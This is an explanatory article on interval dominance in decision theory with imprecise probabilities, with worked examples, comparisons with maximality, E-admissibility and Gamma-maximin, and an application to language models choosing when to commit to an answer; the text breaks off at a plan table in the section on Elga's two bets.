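# Interval dominance: a rule for choosing when probabilities are imprecise

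## What does interval dominance tell you to do?

Interval dominance is a rule for choosing between options when you cannot put exact probabilities on what might happen. The usual rule in decision theory, which needs exact probabilities, is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. You calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. If you can only narrow the probabilities to a range, an option will usually have a range of expected utilities. Under interval dominance, you discard an option if the top of its range is below the bottom of some other option's range, and you may choose any option that remains.

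### Why someone might hold a set of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone asked how probable it is that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. They might say 0.75, but they would struggle to explain why they did not say 0.7497 or 0.75001. Theorists of imprecise probabilities represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They call this set a credal set, and some philosophers call it a representor. One can picture it as a committee whose members each hold exact opinions that fit the evidence, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on.

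Thin evidence is a better argument for imprecise probabilities than worries about the fourth decimal place, since one could always round. Suppose you know that a coin is fair, and you have watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Your probability for heads should be about 0.5. For a coin of unknown bias, you might say 0.5 again because nothing favours either side, but you have almost nothing to go on. If you use a single number, you record the same belief in both cases. A credal set can contain only 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown one.

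Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how you learn. One more toss will hardly change your opinion of the familiar coin, and it will change your opinion of the unknown coin a good deal. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not explain why you might sensibly prefer to bet on the familiar coin.

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, described preferences of this kind in 1961. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", though some later experiments found this pattern less often than its reputation suggests. No single distribution makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable. A credal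 set for the urn fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets that of blue range from 0 to 2/3.

Ranges can also come from exact opinions. If you think one event has probability 0.6 and another 0.7, but don't know how they are related, the probability that both happen could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Disagreement among experts can produce ranges too. A panel may hold several different distributions, and their average can contradict points on which every expert agreed.

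The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought that imprecise probabilities come mainly from statistics, because we hardly ever know an exact proportion. *In Defence of Intervals* (Kyburg 1988) gives an example in which we know that between 60% and 70% of the zinc balls in an urn are red, and we know nothing else that bears on the colour of a particular zinc ball. It would then be irrational to pay more than 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if that ball is red, or to sell one for less than 60 cents. We have no grounds for criticising anyone who buys or sells at a price in between. Kyburg's general point was that a reason to avoid some options need not be a reason to take any particular one. Interval dominance is one way to turn that point into a rule.

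### Gambles and their bounds

A gamble is an option described by the utility it yields in each possible state of the world. If f is a gamble and ω is a state, then f(ω) is the utility that f yields when ω is the true state. Under a single distribution p, the expected utility of f is

E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

where the sum runs over all the states. A credal set C supplies one such number for each distribution in it. The smallest of these numbers is the lower expected utility of f, and the largest is its upper expected utility:

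L(f) = min { E_p(f) : p in C }

U(f) = max { E_p(f) : p in C }

These definitions assume that the utilities are exact, so all the imprecision lies in the probabilities, and that the choice does not affect which state is true. Troffaes (2007) makes the second assumption for simplicity in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, which compares the main rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities.

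### The rule

Interval dominance discards a gamble f if some other available gamble g has

L(g) > U(f).

If you drew the two ranges on a line, the whole of g's range would lie to the right of f's. In practice nobody needs to compare every pair of options. The procedure is:

1. Compute the lower and upper expected utility of every option.
2. Find the highest lower expected utility among them.
3. Discard each option whose upper expected utility is below that number, and keep the rest.

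One benchmark is enough because, as Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) explain in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, if any option beats f in this way, the option with the highest lower bound does too. That option is never discarded, since no option has a lower bound above its own, so with finitely many options the rule always leaves at least one. There is also no need to calculate its upper bound. For k options, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, count 2k − 1 optimisation problems in all. The inequality is strict, so an option whose upper bound equals the benchmark stays.

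Before comparing ranges, Troffaes removes every option that is statewise dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Interval dominance alone can miss these cases. For example, a bet that pays 3.9 on heads and nothing on tails is worse than one that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. But for most credal sets their ranges overlap almost completely, so comparing ranges alone would keep both. Nakharutai and colleagues define the rule without this step, so it helps to check which version an author means.

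### A worked example

Troffaes illustrates the rule with a coin. You know only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and you have six options. None of them statewise dominates another.

If you try to maximise expected utility anyway, the best option depends on the exact probability of heads. Below 0.4, it is option 2, which pays 4 on tails. Between 0.4 and 2/3, it is option 3, which pays something either way. Above 2/3, it is option 1, which pays 4 on heads. Your range includes probabilities in all three intervals, and you have no grounds for picking an exact one.

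To apply interval dominance, you need the lowest and highest expected utility of each option. With only two states, expected utility changes in a straight line with the probability of heads, so its extremes are at 0.28 and 0.70. For option 4, the expected utility is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 3 = 2.30 at a probability of 0.28, and 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.25 at 0.70.

| Option | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility | Verdict |
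|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | keep |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | keep |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | keep |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | discard |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keep |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 | keep |

The highest lower bound is 2.35, which belongs to option 5, the sure thing. Option 4 reaches at most 2.30 under any distribution in the credal set, so interval dominance eliminates it. Every other option has an upper bound of at least 2.35 and stays. Other rules for imprecise probabilities discard more options. Option 4 is only narrowly eliminated. Without option 5, the highest lower bound would be option 3's 2.28, and option 4 would survive.

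When there are three or more states, the bounds on expected utility come from a small linear program, because the probabilities must add up to one and can't be set to the ends of their ranges independently. Kikuti and colleagues work through a case with three states and five actions, in which the first state has a probability between 0.10 and 0.35. One action pays 6 in the first state and 4 in the other two, so its expected utility is 4 plus twice the probability of the first state, which is at most 4.7. Another action pays 5 in every state, so the rule discards the action that yields at most 4.7 and keeps the other four.

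### A set of permitted options

Interval dominance rules out one of the six options in the coin example. It doesn't choose among the other five or treat them as equally good. Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a 1985 conference paper that went online in 2013, describe this as the difference between ignorance and indifference. You are indifferent between two options if their expected utilities are exactly equal, but if their ranges overlap, you don't know enough to rank them.

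Being allowed to choose either option is different from being indifferent between them. If you were indifferent between options 1 and 2, adding 0.1 to everything option 1 pays would make you prefer it. Under interval dominance, you may still choose either, because option 1's new range of [1.22, 2.90] still overlaps option 2's range of [1.20, 2.88].

The same goes for Ellsberg's urn. A bet of one unit of utility on red has an expected utility of exactly 1/3, and the same bet on blue has one between 0 and 2/3. A bet on "not red" is worth exactly 2/3, and a bet on "not blue" is worth between 1/3 and 1. The rule discards neither bet in either pair. So interval dominance permits what many people choose, which is red over blue and "not red" over "not blue", while expected utility with a single distribution cannot. But it also permits the opposite choices, and it doesn't explain why people favour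 the known odds.

### From exact probabilities to total ignorance

How much the rule discards depends on the size of the credal set. At one extreme, the set contains a single distribution, so each option's lower and upper expected utilities are equal. The rule then discards every option whose expected utility is below the highest, which is the same as maximising expected utility. If you knew that the coin was fair, the six options would have expected utilities of 2, 2, 2.5, 1.75, 2.35 and 1.9, and only option 3 would remain.

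At the other extreme, the credal set contains every possible distribution, including those that assign probability 1 to a single state. An option's lower expected utility is then its worst payoff, and its upper expected utility is its best payoff. The rule discards an option only if its best payoff is lower than another option's worst payoff. In the coin example no option meets that condition, because the benchmark is still 2.35 and every option either pays more than that on one side of the coin or pays exactly that on both. Any option that does meet the condition is also statewise dominated, so if you follow Troffaes and remove statewise dominated options first, interval dominance discards nothing more under total ignorance.

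Between the extremes, Troffaes notes, a smaller credal set means a smaller set of permitted options. Removing distributions can raise an option's lower bound or reduce its upper bound, but never the reverse, so an option that has been ruled out stays ruled out. The rule can give a single answer before the probabilities become exact. If you could narrow the probability of heads to between 0.45 and 0.55, option 3 would have a lower bound of 2.45 and no other option would have an upper bound above 2.35, so only option 3 would remain.

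Loui and colleagues show the same effect in a choice about eating a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if the berry is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it is worth −10 if you get hungry later and 0 if you do not. You have eaten four such berries, all good, and you got hungry on three of fourteen earlier trips. With intervals drawn at 99% confidence, the probability that the berry is good runs from 0.35 to 1. The expected utility of eating is between about −16 and 10, and that of leaving is between −5.5 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the rule permits both. At 75% confidence the ranges are 0 to 10 for eating and −3 to −1.5 for leaving, so you should eat the berry.

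They used this to propose a way out of indecision. When the rule leaves several options, the decision-maker moves to narrower intervals until one option wins, provided that the added risk of error is still tolerable. This is reasonable where the intervals come from samples and a confidence level that somebody had to choose anyway. It is harder to see how to apply it where the range reflects disagreement between experts or missing evidence.

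### Where the rule comes from

Interval dominance tells you to reject any choice whose maximum expected utility is below the minimum expected utility of another. The rule dates back at least to 1983, when Kyburg observed in *Rational Belief* that one cannot simply "maximize" an interval and proposed the rule as a principle of rational action. Loui and colleagues used the same ordering two years later and called it dominance. Troffaes refers readers to Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini (2003), *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier*, for the name "interval dominance".

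Kyburg's own example has three choices. The first yields 10 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and −1 otherwise, so its expected utility is at most 1.2. The second's expected utility ranges from 1.5 to 2.3, and the third's from 0.8 to 5.0. The principle rules out the first choice but does not rank the other two. Kyburg considered adding a requirement to pick the choice with the highest minimum, which here is the second, but one could as easily require the highest maximum, which would favor the third. He saw the two requirements as competitors and adopted neither.

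## How does it differ from maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin?

The two requirements that Kyburg considered and left out are themselves decision rules. Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest minimum, and Gamma-maximax picks the one with the highest maximum. (Gamma is a common symbol for the credal set.) Maximality and E-admissibility, like interval dominance, can permit several options, but they often permit fewer. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, but not interval dominance, as the principal candidates for acting on a credal set.

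### The rival rules

Gamma-maximin picks f if L(f) ≥ L(g) for every available g. Troffaes cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper and Berger's 1985 textbook on statistical decision theory for this rule. The usual argument for it is that no other choice would guarantee you more against an opponent who chose the distribution in the credal set that was worst for you. In the coin example it picks option 5, the sure 2.35. It also accounts for the popular choices with Ellsberg's urn, because the worst case is better for red than for blue, and better for "not red" than for "not blue". Gamma-maximin therefore requires those choices, while interval dominance only permits them.

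The rule is less gloomy than it sounds if the credal set is small. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe the case where you mostly trust one distribution p₀ but allow a share ε of the probability to go anywhere. The lower expected utility of f is then

(1 − ε) × E_p₀(f) + ε × (the worst payoff of f).

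If p₀ treats the coin as fair and ε is 0.1, option 3 scores 2.45 and beats the sure thing.

Gamma-maximax picks f if U(f) ≥ U(g) for every g. It suits someone who cares only about the most optimistic estimate, and in the coin example it picks option 2.

Maximality discards f if some single g has E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in C. Equivalently, it discards f if L(g − f) > 0, where g − f is the gamble that pays the difference between the two in each state. Its main advocate, the statistician Peter Walley, interprets the lower expected utility of a gamble as the highest price you would pay for it. If L(g − f) is positive, you would pay something to swap f for g, so you should not choose f while g is available. Maximality keeps options 1, 2, 3 and 5.

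E-admissibility (E for expectation) keeps an option f if, for at least one p in C, E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every option g. I. J. Good suggested the idea in 1952, and the philosopher Isaac Levi developed it from 1974. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) writes that a rational person may lack definite probabilities, but an admissible option must still maximise expected utility under some distribution. E-admissibility keeps options 1, 2 and 3.

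Suppose each probability distribution in the credal set represents one expert's opinion. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert ranks it first. An option is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert considers it at least as good as that rival. Jansen and colleagues point out that these can be different experts with very different opinions, so a maximal option may not be any expert's first choice.

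### Comparing ranges and comparing differences

Interval dominance keeps option 6 in the coin example, while maximality discards it because of option 1. Option 6 pays 0.1 more than option 1 on heads and 0.3 less on tails. If h is the probability of heads, option 1's advantage in expected utility is

0.3 × (1 − h) − 0.1 × h = 0.3 − 0.4h,

which falls from 0.188 at h = 0.28 to 0.02 at h = 0.70. Option 1 is therefore better under every distribution in the credal set. Yet its range of [1.12, 2.80] overlaps option 6's range of [0.932, 2.78] almost completely. Interval dominance compares option 1's lowest value, which assumes that h is 0.28, with option 6's highest value, which assumes that h is 0.70. Both assumptions cannot be true of the same coin.

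The ranges leave out how the options are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The probability of heads on the first toss and the probability of heads on the first two tosses both range from 0 to 1, although two heads in a row can never be more likely than heads on the first toss.

In *Archimedean Choice Functions*, De Bock (2020) derives maximality and E-admissibility from axioms, one of which is that subtracting the same gamble from every option should not change the choice. Interval dominance violates this axiom. If you subtract option 6 from both options, option 1 becomes a gamble worth between 0.02 and 0.188, and option 6 becomes 0. Interval dominance then discards option 6, which it had kept before. This is a good reason not to treat interval dominance as a complete account of rational choice.

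For some pairs of options, the two rules must agree. To see when, write out the quantity that each rule requires to be positive before it discards f because of g:

Interval dominance: L(g) − U(f) = min { E_p(g) − E_q(f) : p and q in C }

Maximality: L(g − f) = min { E_p(g) − E_p(f) : p in C }

Interval dominance can evaluate each option under a different distribution, while maximality evaluates both under the same one. Interval dominance therefore takes a minimum over more combinations, so L(g) − U(f) is at most L(g − f). The two values are equal exactly when a single distribution gives g its lowest expected utility and f its highest.

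That always happens when either option has a fixed payoff, so the rules agree about a choice between taking a bet and declining it. It also happens with options 1 and 2, because the probability of heads that is best for one is worst for the other. The third case is when the distributions used for the two options can vary separately. Suppose that options 1 and 6 depended on different coins, each with a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, and that your credal set allowed every combination. Under one distribution in the set, option 1 would be worth 1.12 and option 6 would be worth 2.78, so maximality would not rule out option 6 in favour of option 1. If every pair on the menu falls under one of these cases, interval dominance and maximality permit exactly the same options.

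### How the rules fit together

Troffaes proves that every Gamma-maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible choice is maximal, and every maximal choice survives interval dominance. Every Gamma-maximin choice is also maximal. The proof uses only the definitions and the assumption that the credal set contains the distributions that attain the upper and lower expected utilities.

1. Suppose f is a Gamma-maximax choice. Some p in C gives f its upper expected utility, so E_p(f) = U(f). For any other option g, E_p(g) ≤ U(g) ≤ U(f). So f is best under p, which makes it E-admissible.
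2. Suppose f is E-admissible, and p is a distribution under which it is best. No g has a higher expected utility than f under p, so no g has a higher one under every distribution. So f is maximal.
3. Suppose interval dominance discards f because L(g) > U(f). Then for every p in C, E_p(g) ≥ L(g) > U(f) ≥ E_p(f). So g is better under every distribution, and f is not maximal. It follows that a maximal option survives interval dominance.
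4. Suppose f is not maximal, because some g is better under every distribution. Take the p that gives g its lower expected utility. Then L(g) = E_p(g) > E_p(f) ≥ L(f), so f is not a Gamma-maximin choice. It follows that a Gamma-maximin choice is maximal.

The other four rules also discard every option that interval dominance discards, so the five rules differ only on options that interval dominance keeps. You can therefore reject option 4 without deciding which rule is correct.

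You cannot settle those disagreements by asking which rule would let someone exploit you. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) shows that, when the only alternative to each bet is no bet, Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility never require you to take every bet in a finite collection that loses money in every state. The total expected utility of such a collection is negative under any p in C, so at least one of the bets has negative expected utility under p, and none of the rules would require you to take it. The same argument covers interval dominance, which agrees with maximality when the only alternative is no bet.

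### Should you be allowed to choose option 5?

Maximality permits option 5, but E-admissibility does not. Option 3 is better than option 5 when the probability of heads is above 0.35, and option 2 is better when it is below 0.4125. So for every probability in the set, some option is better than option 5, but no single option is better for all of them. Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, calls an act like this "never Bayes but never beaten", where "Bayes" means best under some distribution in the set.

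Troffaes argues for leaving out the option worth 2.35. A lottery that gives you option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 with a probability of 80% is better whichever way the coin lands. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails.

No lottery can be better than an E-admissible option under every distribution. If f is best under p, every other option has an expected utility of at most E_p(f) under p, and so does any average of them. Conversely, Schervish and colleagues prove that if the credal set includes its boundary, then for any option that is not E-admissible, some lottery over E-admissible options is better than it under every distribution. Walley had already shown that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices if you can choose any lottery over your options. In the coin example, adding the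 20/80 lottery to the menu makes even interval dominance discard option 5, because the highest lower bound rises from 2.35 to 2.4.

The dispute is therefore about menus that do not include lotteries. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley (2015) argues for maximality on these menus, because it is odd to reject an option on the grounds that it would be a bad choice from a longer menu. Bradley also objects that E-admissibility violates union consistency, which requires that if you are willing to choose steak when the alternative is fish, and when it is chicken, you should be willing to choose steak when all three are available.

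In Bradley's counterexample, you can bet on a coin of unknown bias or decline. One bet wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, and the other loses 5 on heads and wins 10 on tails. Declining is E-admissible when only one of the bets is available, because that bet might have a negative expected utility. Declining is no longer E-admissible when both are available, because whatever the coin's bias, at least one of them has an expected utility of at least 2.5.

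A defender of E-admissibility could accept this result. The possibility that heads is improbable is a reason to decline the bet on heads when it is the only bet available, but a reason to bet on tails when that bet is available too. The steak example lacks this feature, so it supports union consistency less strongly than it first appears to.

De Bock derives both maximality and E-admissibility from axioms. Given background conditions that both rules satisfy, maximality follows if an option is permitted from a menu exactly when it is permitted against each alternative separately. E-admissibility follows if you should reject any option that you would reject if lotteries were also available. A rule that meets both requirements has to maximise expected utility under a single distribution, so anyone whose credal set contains more than one distribution must give up one of the requirements.

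Schervish and colleagues consider relying on pairwise comparisons a limitation. In their example, there are three states and three acts, which pay (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). All three acts have an expected utility of 0.2 under the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The credal set leaves out that distribution but includes others as close to it as you like. The third act is not best under any distribution in the set, but no lottery over the other two is better under all of them. So maximality permits the third act even when lotteries are allowed, while E-admissibility rules it out. Adding the missing distribution makes the third act E-admissible but doesn't change which acts maximality permits. E-admissibility can therefore distinguish beliefs that maximality cannot. But the beliefs in this example differ only by a single point on the edge of the credal set, and few people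 could say whether their beliefs include it, so the lottery argument matters more in practice.

Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise between E-admissibility and maximality. They keep an option if, for each rival, some expert considers the option at least as good, and those experts' distributions are no more than a chosen distance apart. A distance of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough distance gives maximality. Option 5 needs one expert who puts the probability of heads at 0.35 or less and another who puts it at 0.4125 or more. Those opinions are only about 0.06 apart, so option 5 narrowly misses being E-admissible.

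Bradley thinks that maximality rules out too little. Take a coin of unknown bias again, and compare a bet that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads with a bet that pays 1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny bonus whatever happens. The ten-toss bet is better only if heads is almost impossible or almost certain, yet maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility all permit it. Bradley concludes that maximality is necessary but not sufficient for a choice to be rational.

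### The cost of getting a single answer

Gamma-maximin does worse in the same example because it requires you to take the ten-toss bet. The ordinary bet's lower expected utility is 0, while the ten-toss bet's is the tiny bonus.

Bradley also shows that a payment you cannot affect can reverse what Gamma-maximin recommends. One bet on the coin pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 2 on heads and 8 on tails. The rule picks the second, whose worst case is 2 instead of 0. Now suppose your choice counts only if a fair die lands on an odd number. If it lands on an even number, you get 6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet you chose. Averaged over the die, the worst case is 3 for the first bet and 1 for the second, so the rule picks the first. The usual theory of expected utility rules out this switch, but someone who dislikes unknown odds might defend it, because the extra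 payment on tails hedges a bet on heads.

Levi proposed using Gamma-maximin only to choose among E-admissible options. Bradley objects that adding an option you do not take can then change your choice. For example, this combined rule picks a sure 3 over a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If you add a bet that loses 1 on heads and pays 8 on tails, the sure 3 is no longer E-admissible, and the rule picks the bet on heads.

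The rules also respond differently to better information. The table applies them to the six coin options with three credal sets.

| Rule | Probability of heads unknown | Between 0.28 and 0.70 | Between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Gamma-maximin | 5 | 5 | 3 |
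| Gamma-maximax | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Under maximality and E-admissibility, as under interval dominance, a discarded option stays discarded as the credal set shrinks. With fewer distributions, it is easier for one option to be better than another under all of them, and harder for an option to be best under at least one. Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax usually select a single option however little you know, and learning more can change the selection to an option that was previously rejected. For example, Gamma-maximin selects the sure thing when you know nothing about the coin, and option 3 once you know that it is nearly fair.

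A single answer from Gamma-maximin is convenient if you have to act, and it makes further research easier to value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility do not give information a single value until you add a convention for choosing among the options they leave. But the answer Gamma-maximin gives under total ignorance comes from its focus on the worst case, and someone with the same evidence but a different attitude to unknown odds could reasonably make another choice.

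## When is the rule useful, and when does it permit too much?

Interval dominance permits more options than maximality or E-admissibility, so the main reason to use it is its simplicity. You need only the lowest and highest expected utility of each option, and you can calculate these one option at a time. This makes the rule useful as a first step before a stricter one. But calculating the ranges separately also causes most of the rule's problems, because options often depend on the same uncertain facts and separate ranges leave this out.

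### A cheap first filter

The stricter rules, maximality and E-admissibility, also discard every option that interval dominance discards, so you can apply interval dominance first and then use one of them on the remaining options. Troffaes counts about 2n linear programs for interval dominance with n options, and n² − n for maximality, which compares every option with every other. With ten options, that is about 20 programs versus 90, and with a hundred, about 200 versus 9,900.

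Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, tested whether the filter saves time. They generated random decision problems with 4 or 64 states and 16, 64 or 256 options. For each size they used ten kinds of problem, ranging from those where both rules keep a single option to those where both keep every option, and they ran each case 100 times. They timed three algorithms for maximality with and without the filter. The filter sped up only one, an algorithm by Jansen and colleagues that solves one large linear program for each option. It slowed down the other two, which were already about ten times as fast. Their new algorithm, without the filter, was the fastest in every case.

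That algorithm picks any distribution in the credal set and ranks the options by expected utility under it. An option lower in the ranking cannot beat a higher one under every distribution, so the algorithm compares each option only with those above it. If just one of ten options is maximal, this takes 9 linear programs, fewer than the filter alone needs. If all ten are maximal, it takes 45, and the filter would add about 20 more without removing any options.

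In 2021, Nakharutai and colleagues made the filter itself faster. Their method stops calculating an option's upper expected utility once it is clear whether the value will be above or below the benchmark. In tests on 500 random problems per case, it was faster than the standard method, except when the constraints that define the credal set far outnumbered the options and states. They timed interval dominance alone, so the result doesn't show whether the faster filter would now speed up their algorithm for maximality.

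The filter is therefore less useful to someone with good software than you would expect from the count of 20 against 90. It is more useful if you are working by hand or have only a list of ranges that other people have calculated.

### When should a language model commit to an answer?

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use interval dominance as the final rule instead of a filter in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They train several variants of a language model on the same data and record the lowest and highest probability that the variants give to each possible answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that the rule does not eliminate.

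On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. The rule also made the system more cautious when its evidence was worse. When the researchers corrupted the text supplied with the questions, the system committed to a single answer on 65% to 71% of them, down from 87% to 92%.

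Manchingal and colleagues point out that interval dominance needs only the bounds for each answer, while maximality and E-admissibility need the full credal set. But for multiple-choice questions they already have the probabilities from every variant, so they could apply maximality by checking whether one answer ranks above another in every variant. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* similarly notes that, in simulations, the same stored expected utilities are enough to apply all three rules.

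Interval dominance can fail to rule out an answer even when every variant prefers another. Suppose one variant gives answer A a probability of 0.50 and answer B 0.40, while another gives A 0.35 and B 0.30. Both prefer A, but the system does not rule out B because A's lowest probability, 0.35, is below B's highest, 0.40. Adding variants can only widen the ranges or leave them unchanged, so it never makes the system commit more often. This caution may be worthwhile if wrong answers would do serious harm, but some of it comes from comparing A's probability under one variant with B's under another.

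### Turning down a free bonus

Take any option f and add a bonus c to what it pays in every state. The improved option has a lower expected utility of L(f) + c, so interval dominance discards the original only if

c > U(f) − L(f).

The bonus has to be larger than the width of the option's range. Option 1 in the coin example has a range of 1.12 to 2.80, a width of 1.68, so the bare rule would let you choose it over an otherwise identical option that pays 1.6 more whatever happens.

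Chandler gives a simple case in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. There are two states, and the credal set contains one distribution that gives the first state probability 1 and another that gives the second state probability 1. One act pays 2 in the first state and 4 in the second, and the other pays 1 and 3. Their expected payoffs range over [2, 4] and [1, 3]. These intervals overlap, so the rule permits the second act even though it pays 1 less in both states. Maximality, E-admissibility, Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax all reject it.

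If you follow Troffaes and remove statewise dominated options first, you avoid this mistake, but only when the dominance has no exceptions, however minor. Suppose Chandler's example had a third state, with a probability of at most 1%, in which the first act yields 3 and the second yields 3.01. The first act would no longer dominate the second statewise, but its expected utility would still be higher by at least 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.99, under every distribution. The ranges would overlap almost as much as before, so interval dominance would permit both acts.

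### A background that both options share

A similar problem arises when your total utility depends on something that your choice does not affect. Suppose A has an expected utility of exactly 1 and B has an expected utility of exactly 0, so interval dominance permits only A. Now add to both options the same background utility, whose expected value could be anywhere from −10 to 10. The range for A becomes [−9, 11] and the range for B becomes [−10, 10], so interval dominance permits both. Maximality still permits only A, because the background cancels out and A is better by 1 under every distribution.

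Removing statewise dominated options eliminates B if A pays 1 for certain and B pays nothing. It doesn't eliminate B if A is instead a bet on a fair coin that pays 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because A is then worse than B on tails, even though its expected utility is still 1.

To see how large a background the rule can tolerate, call the better option g, the worse one f and the background h. If the credal set lets the expected utility of the background vary separately from those of the options, then the lower bounds of g and h add up, and so do the upper bounds of f and h:

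L(g + h) − U(f + h) = [L(g) − U(f)] − [U(h) − L(h)].

The verdict still holds only if the original gap between the two ranges is larger than the width of the background's range. In the example, the gap is 1 and the width is 20, so the verdict is lost. This depends on how imprecise the background's expected utility is, not on how risky the background is. A gamble of a million on a fair coin has an expected utility of exactly 0, so adding it to both options changes nothing. The long-run future, as a background, has a much wider range.

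Adding a shared background h to two options can stop interval dominance from discarding one of them, but it can never make the rule discard the other instead. If the rule discards f because of g, then E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in the credal set. Adding E_p(h) to both sides gives E_p(g + h) > E_p(f + h) for every p. The upper expected utility of g + h is therefore higher than that of f + h, so the lower expected utility of f + h cannot exceed it. This holds even if the background is related to the options. A related background can also hedge one of the options and so lead the rule to discard an option it had kept, but maximality always discards that option too.

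You can often avoid the problem by leaving out of the calculation the parts of the future that your choice doesn't affect, but you have to know which parts those are. Once you subtract what two options have in common, you are comparing their differences, as maximality does.

### Choices in sequence

Dynamic programming solves a series of choices backwards, which can save a lot of work. You start with the last choice, discard the options your rule rejects there, and carry the others back to the choice before. This gives the same result as comparing complete plans only if no plan you would permit at the start includes an option you would reject at a later choice. Troffaes, citing a 2004 paper written with Gert de Cooman, warns that dynamic programming does not work for interval dominance, and recommends maximality or E-admissibility for choices in sequence.

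Interval dominance can permit a worse plan just because both plans share an outcome with an imprecise expected utility. You are about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you can either take a bet with an expected utility of exactly 1 or take nothing. If it lands tails, you have no choice and receive something with an expected utility between −10 and 10. After the coin lands heads, interval dominance requires you to take the bet. Before the toss, the plan to take it has a range of [−4.5, 5.5], and the plan to take nothing has a range of [−5, 5]. These ranges overlap only because of the tails outcome, which is the same under both plans, but the overlap means the rule permits both.

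Kikuti and colleagues found another case in which the rule permits a plan at the start but rejects part of it later. They work backwards anyway, on the principle that the best way to continue from some point depends only on what can happen after it. Their procedure applies the rule at the last choices, combines the permitted options into partial plans, and applies the rule to those plans at the choice before, until it reaches the start. The alternative is to list every complete plan, which soon becomes impractical. The permitted options can still form many combinations. If chance can lead to three different choices, each with two permitted options, there are eight. Each plan's expected utility also involves products of unknown probabilities, which makes its bounds hard to find. Kikuti and colleagues show how to find them with linear programs when the limits on each probability do not depend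 on the others.

In the coin example, working backwards correctly discards the plan to take nothing on heads, and the mistake comes from comparing the ranges of complete plans. If one continuation is better than another under every distribution, switching to it improves the whole plan under every distribution that gives you some chance of facing that choice. So if every distribution in the credal set gives you some chance of facing each such choice, working backwards with interval dominance never removes a plan that maximality would keep.

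### Elga's two bets

Comparing complete plans sometimes gives the stricter answer. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. You know that you will be offered A and then B, you care only about money, and your opinion of H will not change in between. If you take both, you gain $5 whether or not H is true.

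Suppose your probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth between −5 and 12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and 10. Both ranges include zero, so if you consider each bet separately, interval dominance lets you refuse both and end up with nothing. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that rational people must have exact probabilities.

If you took the other side of both bets, you would lose $5 whatever happened. Interval dominance lets you accept even this pair, because each bet still has a range of expected values that includes zero. Maximality and E-admissibility do too, so these bets give no reason to prefer either rule to interval dominance.

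The result changes if you choose a complete plan before the first bet:

| Plan | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Lower expected gain | Upper expected gain | Verdict |
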